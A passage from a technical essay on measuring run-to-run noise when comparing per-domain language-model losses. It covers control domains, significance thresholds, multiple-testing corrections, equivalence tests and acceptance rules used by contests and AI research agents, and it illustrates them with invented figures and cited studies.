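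Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, instead reworded 150 requests that ask a model to call software tools, without changing their meaning. They reported that this was 11 to 58 times noisier than repeating the original requests. But these ratios compare the spread of individual answers across rewordings with the spread of the whole score across repeats. Two wordings with identical average accuracy have a listed spread of 5.2 percentage points, which is what two changed answers out of 750 produce. Dividing the spreads for rewordings by $\sqrt{150}$ puts them on the scale of the whole score and lowers the ratios to between about 0.9 and 4.7. An estimate from modified reruns can be compared with one from repeats only if both describe the same average over the same amount of text.

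The team also has to name its control domains before it sees the results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to decide that any domain that moved was affected by the intervention. Suppose it scores 15 domains with equal, independent noise, and the intervention affects none of them. If the team picks the five domains that moved least as its controls, their typical change will be only about 30% of the true noise, and chance changes on the other ten will look like effects.

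### Why an unaffected domain is rare

Changing the data mixture affects the loss on nearly every domain, because more of one kind of text means less of another. Suppose recipe B replaces 10% of the training tokens with legal text, cutting every other source by the same proportion, and the loss on code falls by 0.05 nats for every doubling of the code data (both numbers are invented). Code now has 10% less data, so its loss rises by $0.05\times\log_2(1/0.9)=0.0076$ nats, nearly twice the invented run noise of 0.004. The loss on other domains rises too, so the result looks like an unlucky run. The team could keep all the old text and train for longer, but then every domain benefits from the extra steps.

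The domain labels overlap too. Many source files begin with a copyright notice and a licence, so legal text may directly help a model predict part of the code domain.

Skills also transfer between domains that share no documents. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* describes a chess model that had no training signal on any move made in response to check. In check positions with at least two legal replies, the legal reply it rated most probable matched the player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% for chance. The rest of the training data was enough for the model to learn most of what it needed to rank legal replies, although it still gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check.

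Removing text can harm related domains while helping others. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models of four sizes on web text from which they had removed the most medical fifth of the tokens. At every size, the model's loss on ordinary non-medical documents was 0.02 to 0.03 nats lower than that of a model trained on the full text for the same number of steps, probably because it saw more text of that kind. But its loss on correct answers was 0.30 to 0.49 nats higher for biology questions and 1.24 to 1.39 nats higher for medical questions. The removal affected even the general documents, and a team that chose biology as its control domain would have mistaken a large real effect for noise.

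Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead treated a rise in biology loss as unwanted damage, because they wanted to remove medical knowledge and preserve related skills. For the same rise in medical loss, filtering individual tokens raised biology loss less than filtering whole documents did. They also report "no noticeable degradation" on multiple-choice tests in the subjects they meant to keep, but a score on a few hundred questions has a margin of error of several percentage points, so such a test could miss a smaller drop.

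In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed chosen topics from a collection of children's stories and trained each 26-million-parameter model with three seeds. They express loss on the other stories as a compute ratio, the fraction of the baseline's training at which it reached the same loss. The filtered models averaged 0.96, which the paper describes as close to the baseline. If the loss were still falling by 0.1 nats per doubling of training, a ratio of 0.96 would correspond to a rise of about 0.006 nats. That rise is too small to matter when showing that a filter is selective, but it is larger than the invented run noise on code.

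### A claim that removing data left other domains unharmed

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, make the stronger claim that removing one domain from the training data left the loss on a control domain unchanged within a stated margin. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict hidden amino acids in a protein from the rest of its sequence, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing the viral proteins changed the loss on 3,000 held-out sequences from the control domain, non-viral proteins, by at most 0.008 nats at any size. The paper concludes that this change is equivalent to zero within a margin of ±0.02 ($p < 3\times10^{-12}$).

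That p-value covers only the choice of test sequences, not run noise, because the researchers trained just one model for each size and data set. For a change of 0.008 in a single pair of models, the conclusion holds at the usual 5% level only if the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is below $(0.02-0.008)/1.645=0.0073$ nats.

The control domain roughly limits how large this noise can be. If the difference between two runs had a standard deviation of 0.011 nats, all five changes would fall within ±0.008 only about 4% of the time. The noise is therefore probably smaller than that, provided it is similar at all sizes and does not cancel real effects. With a standard deviation of 0.011, the average change over the five sizes would have a standard error of 0.005, and even an average of 0.008 would be within the margin. So the claim is reasonably secure for the average over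 model sizes, but not for each size separately.

The same limit is useful for judging the effect on viral proteins:

| Model size (parameters) | Rise in loss on viral proteins (nats) | Multiple of the largest control change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.8 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 2.4 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 9 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 16 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 22 |

Run noise is not a plausible explanation for the effect in models with 150 million parameters or more. For the smallest model, the effect is smaller than the largest change on proteins that the filter was not supposed to affect. Maiwald and colleagues report a p-value of $4\times10^{-35}$ for this model, but it also leaves out run noise, so it does not show that the filter caused the difference.

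Another of their tests measures how precisely the models predict which amino acids touch when a protein folds. At 650 million parameters, the researchers compared four filters of different strictness with one unfiltered model. The filters changed precision on non-viral proteins by −0.57 to +0.73 percentage points. The paper reports the largest gain as statistically significant, but the test was again across proteins. If the four values are normally distributed, their range of 1.30 points suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6 for a single run. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.9, so a gain of 0.73 could easily be chance. On viral proteins, the narrowest filter lowered precision by 0.41 points, also within this noise, but the widest lowered it by 3.60 points, well outside the noise.

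### When the estimate is too small

Sharing a seed can make the spread too small. If all eight of the invented team's runs start from the same weights and use the same data order, they may share some of their run noise, which then cancels along with the baseline's error. In *Does the Mixer Matter?*, described in the previous section, the difference between two models with the same seeds varied far less than it would have between independent runs. If runs with the same seed share half of the run variance, the spread of the changes, apart from real effects, will be only 71% of the run noise. That figure is suitable for comparing two recipes with the same seed, but it is too low for comparing runs with different seeds.

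An intervention can also change the noise. For instance, a higher learning rate can make losses vary more between seeds. If half of the interventions double the run noise and the others leave it unchanged, the pooled estimate is $\sqrt{(1+4)/2}\approx1.6$ times the baseline's noise, which is too low for the runs with doubled noise and too high for the rest.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, tested whether this happens, though they measured the cost and success of AI agents that repair software, not loss. They ran eight unmodified set-ups three times each to measure noise, then tried three ways of making each one cheaper, which gave 24 combinations. They ran 15 of these only once and assumed that each was as noisy as the unmodified agent. To check this assumption, they ran the other nine three times. The noise in cost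 was lower than the unmodified agent's in seven of the nine, 1.38 times as high in one and 2.39 times as high in the last.

Hu and colleagues treated the last combination as an exception and used its own, larger noise estimate. But with three runs on each side, the ratio of two estimated standard deviations exceeds 2.39 about 15% of the time even when the true noise is equal. Among nine independent checks, at least one ratio would be that large about 77% of the time. The check can also miss real differences. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would detect a true doubling of the noise in a single combination only 17% of the time. As a more useful check, they multiplied the assumed noise by 1.5, and all the effects they had classed as robust in single runs remained so. A team with one run per intervention can do the same with its losses.

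The most misleading estimates come from incidental repeats that cover only some categories. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) tested methods that rewrite the instructions AI agents read before using a software tool. The score is again a cost for agents rather than a loss. The benchmark has 20 task families, each built around one tool. Whenever a method left a tool's instructions unedited, Huang could measure noise without extra runs by comparing that evaluation with the original one.

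For one of the two models, these repeats covered all 20 families and gave nearly the right answer. For the other model, sol, they covered only 11 families. The table compares them with a direct estimate from repeated evaluations of the original instructions in all 20 families. The ranges contain 95% of the ratios between two evaluations of identical text. A "win" is a fall in cost of more than 10%.

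| Estimate for sol | Families covered | Range of ratios | False wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free repeats | 11 of 20 | 0.92 to 1.17 | 0% |
| Direct | 20 of 20 | 0.71 to 1.41 | 9.2% |

Scores in the 11 families that produced free repeats had an average standard deviation of 0.026 between evaluations, compared with 0.134 for the other nine. The methods edited instructions when something seemed to be going wrong, which happened more often in the noisier families, so those families produced no free repeats. Huang had first concluded from the free repeats that sol was much less noisy than the other model. Direct measurement gave a range of 0.64 to 1.56 for the other model, and most of the apparent difference disappeared.

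Control domains can be unrepresentative in the same way. Teams tend to intervene where a model does badly, such as on a language with little training data, and the domains they leave alone are often large and well covered. If run noise is higher where training data is scarce, a floor measured on ordinary web text will be too low for the domains the team is trying to improve. The team needs repeated runs scored on those domains, even if it can run only a few.

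## Deciding whether a domain has changed

Once the team has results from repeated runs, it can set a threshold for each domain and treat larger differences as real. In the invented example, suppose the two checkpoints the team compared on the eight legal windows are the final checkpoints from recipes A and B. The legal loss is 2.000 nats under A and 1.990 under B. The team wants to know whether the change of recipe caused this fall of 0.010 nats, and whether the losses on code and Greek have changed too.

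### Combining the estimates

The estimates in the previous sections overlap, so adding them all counts some variation twice. On the invented Greek domain, the standard deviation of 0.0071 nats between reruns already includes the checkpoint and window terms. Adding those terms again would give 0.0087 nats.

| Question | Noise in the difference | What it already includes |
|---|---|---|
| Is this checkpoint better on this kind of text? | The paired error across windows | Both models' departures from the shared difficulty |
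| Would this recipe win again on these windows? | Run noise times $\sqrt{1/n_A+1/n_B}$ | Checkpoint wobble and each run's luck with the windows |
| Would this recipe win again on new text of this kind? | The formula below | All of the above |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of runs of each recipe. For new text, the team can use

$$\text{SE}^2=\hat\sigma_{\text{real}}^2\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)+\frac{s_d^2}{K}.$$

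The first term uses the covariance estimated by scoring reruns on separate windows, so it includes only variation that affects all windows. In the second term, $s_d$ is the standard deviation, across the $K$ windows, of the difference between the recipes' average losses. It includes only variation between windows, including any that recurs in every run of a recipe, so no variation is counted twice. For the legal domain, with one run of each recipe, the two terms together give 0.0080 nats, compared with 0.0079 from the reruns alone.

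A team that knows some parts of the noise much less precisely than others can combine them with a simulation. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for detecting benchmark questions that leaked into training data, includes run noise in its intervals this way. For each simulated result, it draws a value from a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom and multiplies it by the standard error of the mean of four runs, which is half the standard deviation between runs.

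### Thresholds from a few runs

If the team knew the run noise exactly, two single runs would have to differ by $1.96\times\sqrt2\times0.0056=0.016$ nats to be significantly different in a two-sided test at the 5% level. But 0.0056 is an estimate from five runs, and if it is too low by chance, an ordinary difference will look large in comparison. Student's $t$ distribution allows for this by using a larger multiplier when there are fewer runs. For five runs the multiplier is 2.78, which raises the threshold to 0.022 nats. The observed difference of 0.010 nats is less than half of that, with a p-value of 0.28.

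The next table shows how the threshold would change if the same estimate of 0.0056 had come from a different number of runs. The last column gives the false-alarm rate for a team that always uses 1.96.

| Runs behind the estimate | Multiplier | Threshold for two single runs (nats) | False alarms with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.101 | 30% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.034 | 19% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.022 | 12% |
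| 10 | 2.26 | 0.018 | 8% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.017 | 6% |

Three runs are rarely enough to set a useful threshold. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate their run noise at 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. With the multiplier of 4.30, two of their single runs would have to differ by 27 points to count as a change, but the largest effect they measured was 6.3 points.

If the team compares its run of B with the average of the five runs of A, the threshold falls to 0.017 nats. This assumes that B is as noisy as A, which isn't always true. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) measured run noise from 0.011 to 0.112 bits per byte across its own recipes for one small language model. With at least two runs of each recipe, the team can use Welch's version of the $t$-test, which estimates the two variances separately.

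### A rerun difference and a seed range

In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against using the largest difference seen between reruns as the threshold, as some teams do instead of applying the multiplier. When they repeated three unchanged set-ups of AI agents that operate websites, the success rate changed by 0.89 to 2.23 percentage points. Each change is a single random draw, so another repeat could easily produce a larger one than any of these.

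Wei and colleagues' alternative uses the number of tasks whose result changed on the second run, which was between 27 and 32 of 224. If each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{27}$ to $\sqrt{32}$ tasks, or 2.3 to 2.5 percentage points. They require an effect of 1.65 standard deviations, or about 3.8 to 4.2 points. They consider this a lower limit because the websites also change between runs.

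The invented legal runs show the same problem. Runs 3 and 5 differ by 0.001 nats, while runs 2 and 3 differ by 0.013. A team with only one of these pairs would have set its noise floor far too low or moderately high, and could not have known which.

The range over several seeds is no better as a test. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) replaced the learned vectors that represent input tokens with fixed binary codes. Over three seeds, mean perplexity was 2.36 with the codes and 2.44 with the learned vectors, and each model's perplexity varied by almost 5% between seeds. Bochkov points out that a seed range is not a confidence interval, and that comparing a difference with it doesn't test whether one model is better or whether the two are equivalent.

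The range usually grows as a team adds runs, while the error in the average shrinks. With three seeds per model and normal noise, a difference between the means must reach about 2.3 standard deviations to pass a 5% test, but the typical range is 1.7. With ten seeds per model, a difference of 0.94 standard deviations is enough, although the typical range is 3.1. A difference larger than the range can therefore be weak evidence when there are few seeds, and one much smaller than the range can be strong evidence when there are many. For Bochkov's models, the ranges imply a standard deviation of about 0.028 nats between runs, so the difference of 0.034 nats in mean loss is about 1.5 standard errors from zero.

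### How many runs to train

With one run of each recipe and a threshold of 0.022, the team would detect a true difference of 0.010 only about one time in six. This chance of detecting a real difference is called the test's power. For 80% power, the formula from the section on reruns uses 0.84 in place of 1.28 and gives five runs of each recipe. Because its multipliers assume the noise is known, five runs would actually give only about 70% power, and the team would need six to reach about 80%. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many runs, about 21 of each recipe.

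The number of runs needed to detect a change depends on the domain. If run noise is 0.0040 on code and 0.0071 on Greek (both invented figures), detecting a change of 0.010 takes four runs of each recipe on code and nine on Greek. Estimates of run noise are very uncertain, so these run counts are too.

Suppose the team adds runs until it has six of each recipe, and the estimates of run noise stay the same. The two sets together give ten degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval falls to 2.23.

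| Domain (invented) | Run noise | Change under B | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.0056 | −0.011 | −0.018 to −0.004 | 0.007 |
| Code | 0.0040 | +0.006 | +0.001 to +0.011 | 0.027 |
| Greek | 0.0071 | −0.006 | −0.015 to +0.003 | 0.17 |

The improvement on law now looks real. The gain on Greek is half as large as in the first pair of runs and could still be noise.

### Testing many domains at once

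The more domains a team tests, the more likely at least one will appear to have changed by chance. If 20 domains have not changed and their errors are independent, testing each at the 5% level gives at least one false alarm with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

Šidák's correction keeps this probability at 5% for the whole set of $m$ tests by using a stricter level for each one:

$$\alpha'=1-(1-0.05)^{1/m}.$$

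For 20 domains, $\alpha'$ is 0.26%. With six runs of each recipe, the multiplier rises from 2.23 to about 4.0, and the threshold for the legal domain rises from 0.007 to 0.013 nats. With one run of each recipe and five reruns to estimate the noise, that threshold would rise from 0.022 to 0.053 nats. The correction raises the threshold more when there are fewer runs, because the $t$ distribution then has heavier tails.

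False-discovery control has a different aim. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the domains that the team reports as changed. In the usual Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\times0.05.$$

It then reports the $k$ domains with the smallest p-values. In the invented results, Šidák's level for three domains is 0.017, so only law passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.050, so both law and code pass.

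Šidák's correction is suitable when a team plans to publish a claim that a particular domain has changed, since one false alarm would be embarrassing. If the team is looking for domains that deserve more runs, it can control the false-discovery rate instead. If it named law in advance as the one domain it wanted to improve, it can test law at the ordinary 5% level and correct only the tests of the other domains.

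A strict correction can also reject many useful changes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compares eight rules for choosing which changes to an AI agent to keep when all the tests reuse one benchmark. One rule resembles Bonferroni's correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests and is almost the same as Šidák's. Over 30 seeds, this rule improved the agent by an average of 2.35 percentage points, compared with 7.04 for keeping whichever candidate scored best. But in one seed, three of the 14 changes accepted by the more lenient rule were false improvements, while the strict rule accepted no changes. The paper's own method gained 7.02 points on average and accepted no false improvements in that seed, so a team doesn't always have to give up real gains to avoid false ones.

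### Domains that share the same runs

The 64% figure holds only if errors are independent across domains, but a run that learned well by chance may have a lower loss on many domains at once. If the errors were identical across all 20 domains, the probability of any false alarm would be only 5%, but a false alarm in one domain would mean false alarms in all 20. The expected number of false alarms is one in both cases. With normal errors, Šidák's correction still keeps the probability of any false alarm within the chosen limit when domains are correlated, though it is stricter than necessary.

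Counting how many domains improved is therefore misleading. If nothing has changed and the domains are independent, at least 15 of 20 will move in the same direction about 4% of the time. If the changes have a correlation of 0.3 between domains, this happens about 40% of the time. The design effect from the section on windows is $1+19\times0.3=6.7$ here, so an average over the 20 domains has 6.7 times the variance it would have if they were independent. The 20 domains provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and adding more domains cannot replace more runs.

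The same sharing limits what a team gains by pooling its noise estimates. With five reruns, each domain's variance has four degrees of freedom. If 20 domains had equal and independent noise, averaging their variances would give 80. For normal errors with correlation $\rho$ between domains, the squared deviations have correlation $\rho^2$, and the effective number of degrees of freedom is

$$\nu_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m\nu}{1+(m-1)\rho^2},$$

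where $\nu$ is the number for one domain. This gives about 30 for a correlation of 0.3 and only six for 0.8.

A pooled variance is also wrong for any domain that is unusually noisy or quiet. As a compromise, the team can pool only similar domains and move each domain's variance part of the way towards the group's:

$$\tilde s_i^2=\frac{\nu s_i^2+\nu_0 s_0^2}{\nu+\nu_0}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the group's typical standard deviation, and $\nu_0$ sets how much weight it gets. The weight should be small if the domains' estimates differ by more than chance would explain. If $s_0$ is 0.0080 nats for a group of formal documents and $\nu_0$ is 4, the legal estimate rises from 0.0056 to 0.0069, but the multiplier falls from 2.78 to 2.31 because there are now eight degrees of freedom. The threshold for two single runs therefore hardly changes, at 0.023 nats. If a domain's five reruns happened to agree closely,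 the adjustment would raise its threshold and prevent a false alarm.

### Within the noise is not the same as no effect

The Greek result is within the noise, but recipe B may still have changed performance on Greek. The result's 95% interval includes a gain of 0.015 nats, which is larger than the measured gain on law. To claim that a domain has not changed, the team needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any change large enough to matter.

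The team first chooses a margin, the largest change it would accept as unimportant. It should base the margin on the consequences of a change rather than on the noise. Suppose the code loss falls by 0.05 nats for every doubling of the code data, as in the previous section, and the team would accept the equivalent of losing 15% of its code data. The margin is then about 0.012 nats, which the team also adopts for Greek. The team has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it could always find one just wide enough to pass.

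It then tests whether the change is above −0.012 and whether it is below +0.012, each at the 5% level. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the margin. For code, the interval runs from +0.002 to +0.010, so both tests pass. The estimate is 2.6 standard errors from both zero and the margin, so recipe B probably does harm code, but by less than the team had agreed to accept. For Greek, the interval runs from −0.013 to +0.001, so the team can claim neither a change nor equivalence.

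A single pair of runs could not have passed, even with identical losses. With run noise of 0.0040 estimated from five reruns, the 90% interval extends 0.0121 nats on either side of the difference, which is too wide. To claim that every control domain is unchanged, the team needs each one to pass, but it can test them all at the 5% level. One failure blocks the claim, so extra domains make a false claim less likely.

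### Rules that contests and AI agents use

Contests and automated research systems need fixed rules for accepting improvements. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) hosts the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a held-out loss of 3.28 nats as fast as possible. In the February 2025 rules, entrants had to provide enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that their mean loss was no higher than 3.28. Because the target is fixed, luck in the previous record's loss doesn't change the loss a new entrant has to reach. If runs varied as much as in the invented legal example, five runs would have to average 0.0094 nats below the target, and 20 runs only 0.0032.

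Zanolini and Le point out that speedrun entrants choose how many runs to make and which logs to post. If an entrant whose true mean is exactly 3.28 tries five separate sets of runs and posts the best, the chance of passing rises from 1% to 4.9%.

Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to train the best small model in ten minutes, required each new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, and entrants had to show this at p < 0.01. Entries that only made training faster, without changing the machine learning, did not need this statistical evidence. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions, many of them small changes to the leading entries. If 2,000 useless changes each had a 1% chance of passing, about 20 would pass. Requiring a minimum gain lowers that chance. OpenAI also reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard, which gave each one new random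 errors.

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that runs experiments and builds each one on the best model so far. If a gain lies inside the measured noise band, the agents must confirm it with a second seed before they adopt the change. Larger gains need only one run, which saves compute. But if the second run only has to beat the current model's recorded score, a useless change would still pass at least one time in three, because among three runs of equally good models, the current model's run is the worst that often.

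Single-run checks are also weak. When Zanolini and Le tested a change that only renamed a variable, a check with one run on each side and no minimum gain accepted it 8 times in 20. They also cite Mengye Ren's *Outerloop* (2026), a 693-run study which estimates that a one-seed check with a floor of 64 steps accepts about one useless change in seven. If the noise is normal, that rate corresponds to a threshold of 1.07 standard deviations of the difference. In the invented legal domain, that threshold is 0.0085 nats, so the first observed fall of 0.010 nats would have passed.

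The next table applies simplified versions of these rules to that domain, with run noise of 0.0056.

| Rule (invented legal domain) | A useless change passes | A true gain of 0.010 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, any gain | 50% | 90% |
| One run each, gain of at least 0.005 | 26% | 74% |
| Two new runs, both better than the old one | 33% | 83% |
| Three runs each, average gain of at least 0.0046 | 16% | 88% |
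| Six runs each, p < 0.01 for a gain | 1% | 63% |

A lenient rule can be reasonable early in a search, when the team will retest the changes that pass. But those changes will usually look better than they are, because the rule favors changes that got lucky in testing. In a simulation by Zanolini and Le, the runs used to decide acceptance showed a total gain of 6.974 bits per byte, while the true total was 3.194. They recommend measuring an accepted gain with new runs.

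### Whether training logs can replace some of the runs

A team that can't afford more runs might try to get more information from the ones it has. If runs with a high loss early in training also tend to finish with a high loss, the early loss explains part of the run noise. Let $Y$ be a run's final score and $X$ a statistic from its training log. The adjusted score is

$$Y_{\text{adj}}=Y-\theta(X-\bar X),$$

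where $\theta$ is the slope that best predicts $Y$ from $X$. If the two have correlation $\rho$ and the team knows the slope exactly, the adjustment reduces the variance by a fraction $\rho^2$. The team has to fit the slope separately for each recipe. A shared adjustment could remove part of the real difference, because one recipe may have a lower early loss precisely because it is better.

In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) tested this with 450 runs of three image classifiers on three datasets. The adjustment used the validation loss a third of the way through training. With 50 runs per model, it narrowed the confidence interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. With ten runs per model, it widened all nine intervals, because the error in estimating the slope outweighed the benefit. Adding only about ten runs to each model's 50 would narrow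 the interval as much as the best result, 8.8%.

Huang searched the logs for a better statistic, with between 672 and 1,719 candidates for each model and dataset. Choosing the one with the highest correlation increased the variance in six of the nine cases, even though every case contained a useful statistic in hindsight. Language-model losses could behave differently from image accuracies, but a team with six runs per recipe has little chance of estimating the slope well. It should choose any such statistic before looking at the final losses and also report the unadjusted interval.

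### What a report should state

*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), which trains a language model on tasks that the model generates itself, reports its uncertainty clearly. The paper states that its intervals leave out variation between runs, which was large: one score was 0.28 with one seed and 0.58 with another. It notes that its 24 main comparisons are not corrected for multiple tests, and that even agreement in sign across four runs gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0625. It also labels the analyses that were added after the data were seen.

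For per-domain losses, a reader needs to know:

- whether the claim is about a checkpoint, a kind of text or a training recipe;
- the number of tokens, documents and windows in each domain, and whether both models used the same windows, hardware and software;
- the number of runs of each recipe, what differed between them, and each run's loss;
- whether each "±" is a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval, with the multiplier and degrees of freedom;
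- which sources of variation the noise estimate leaves out;
- how many domains and recipes the team tested, including those it doesn't report, and any correction it used;
- which domains, thresholds and equivalence margins the team chose before seeing the results.
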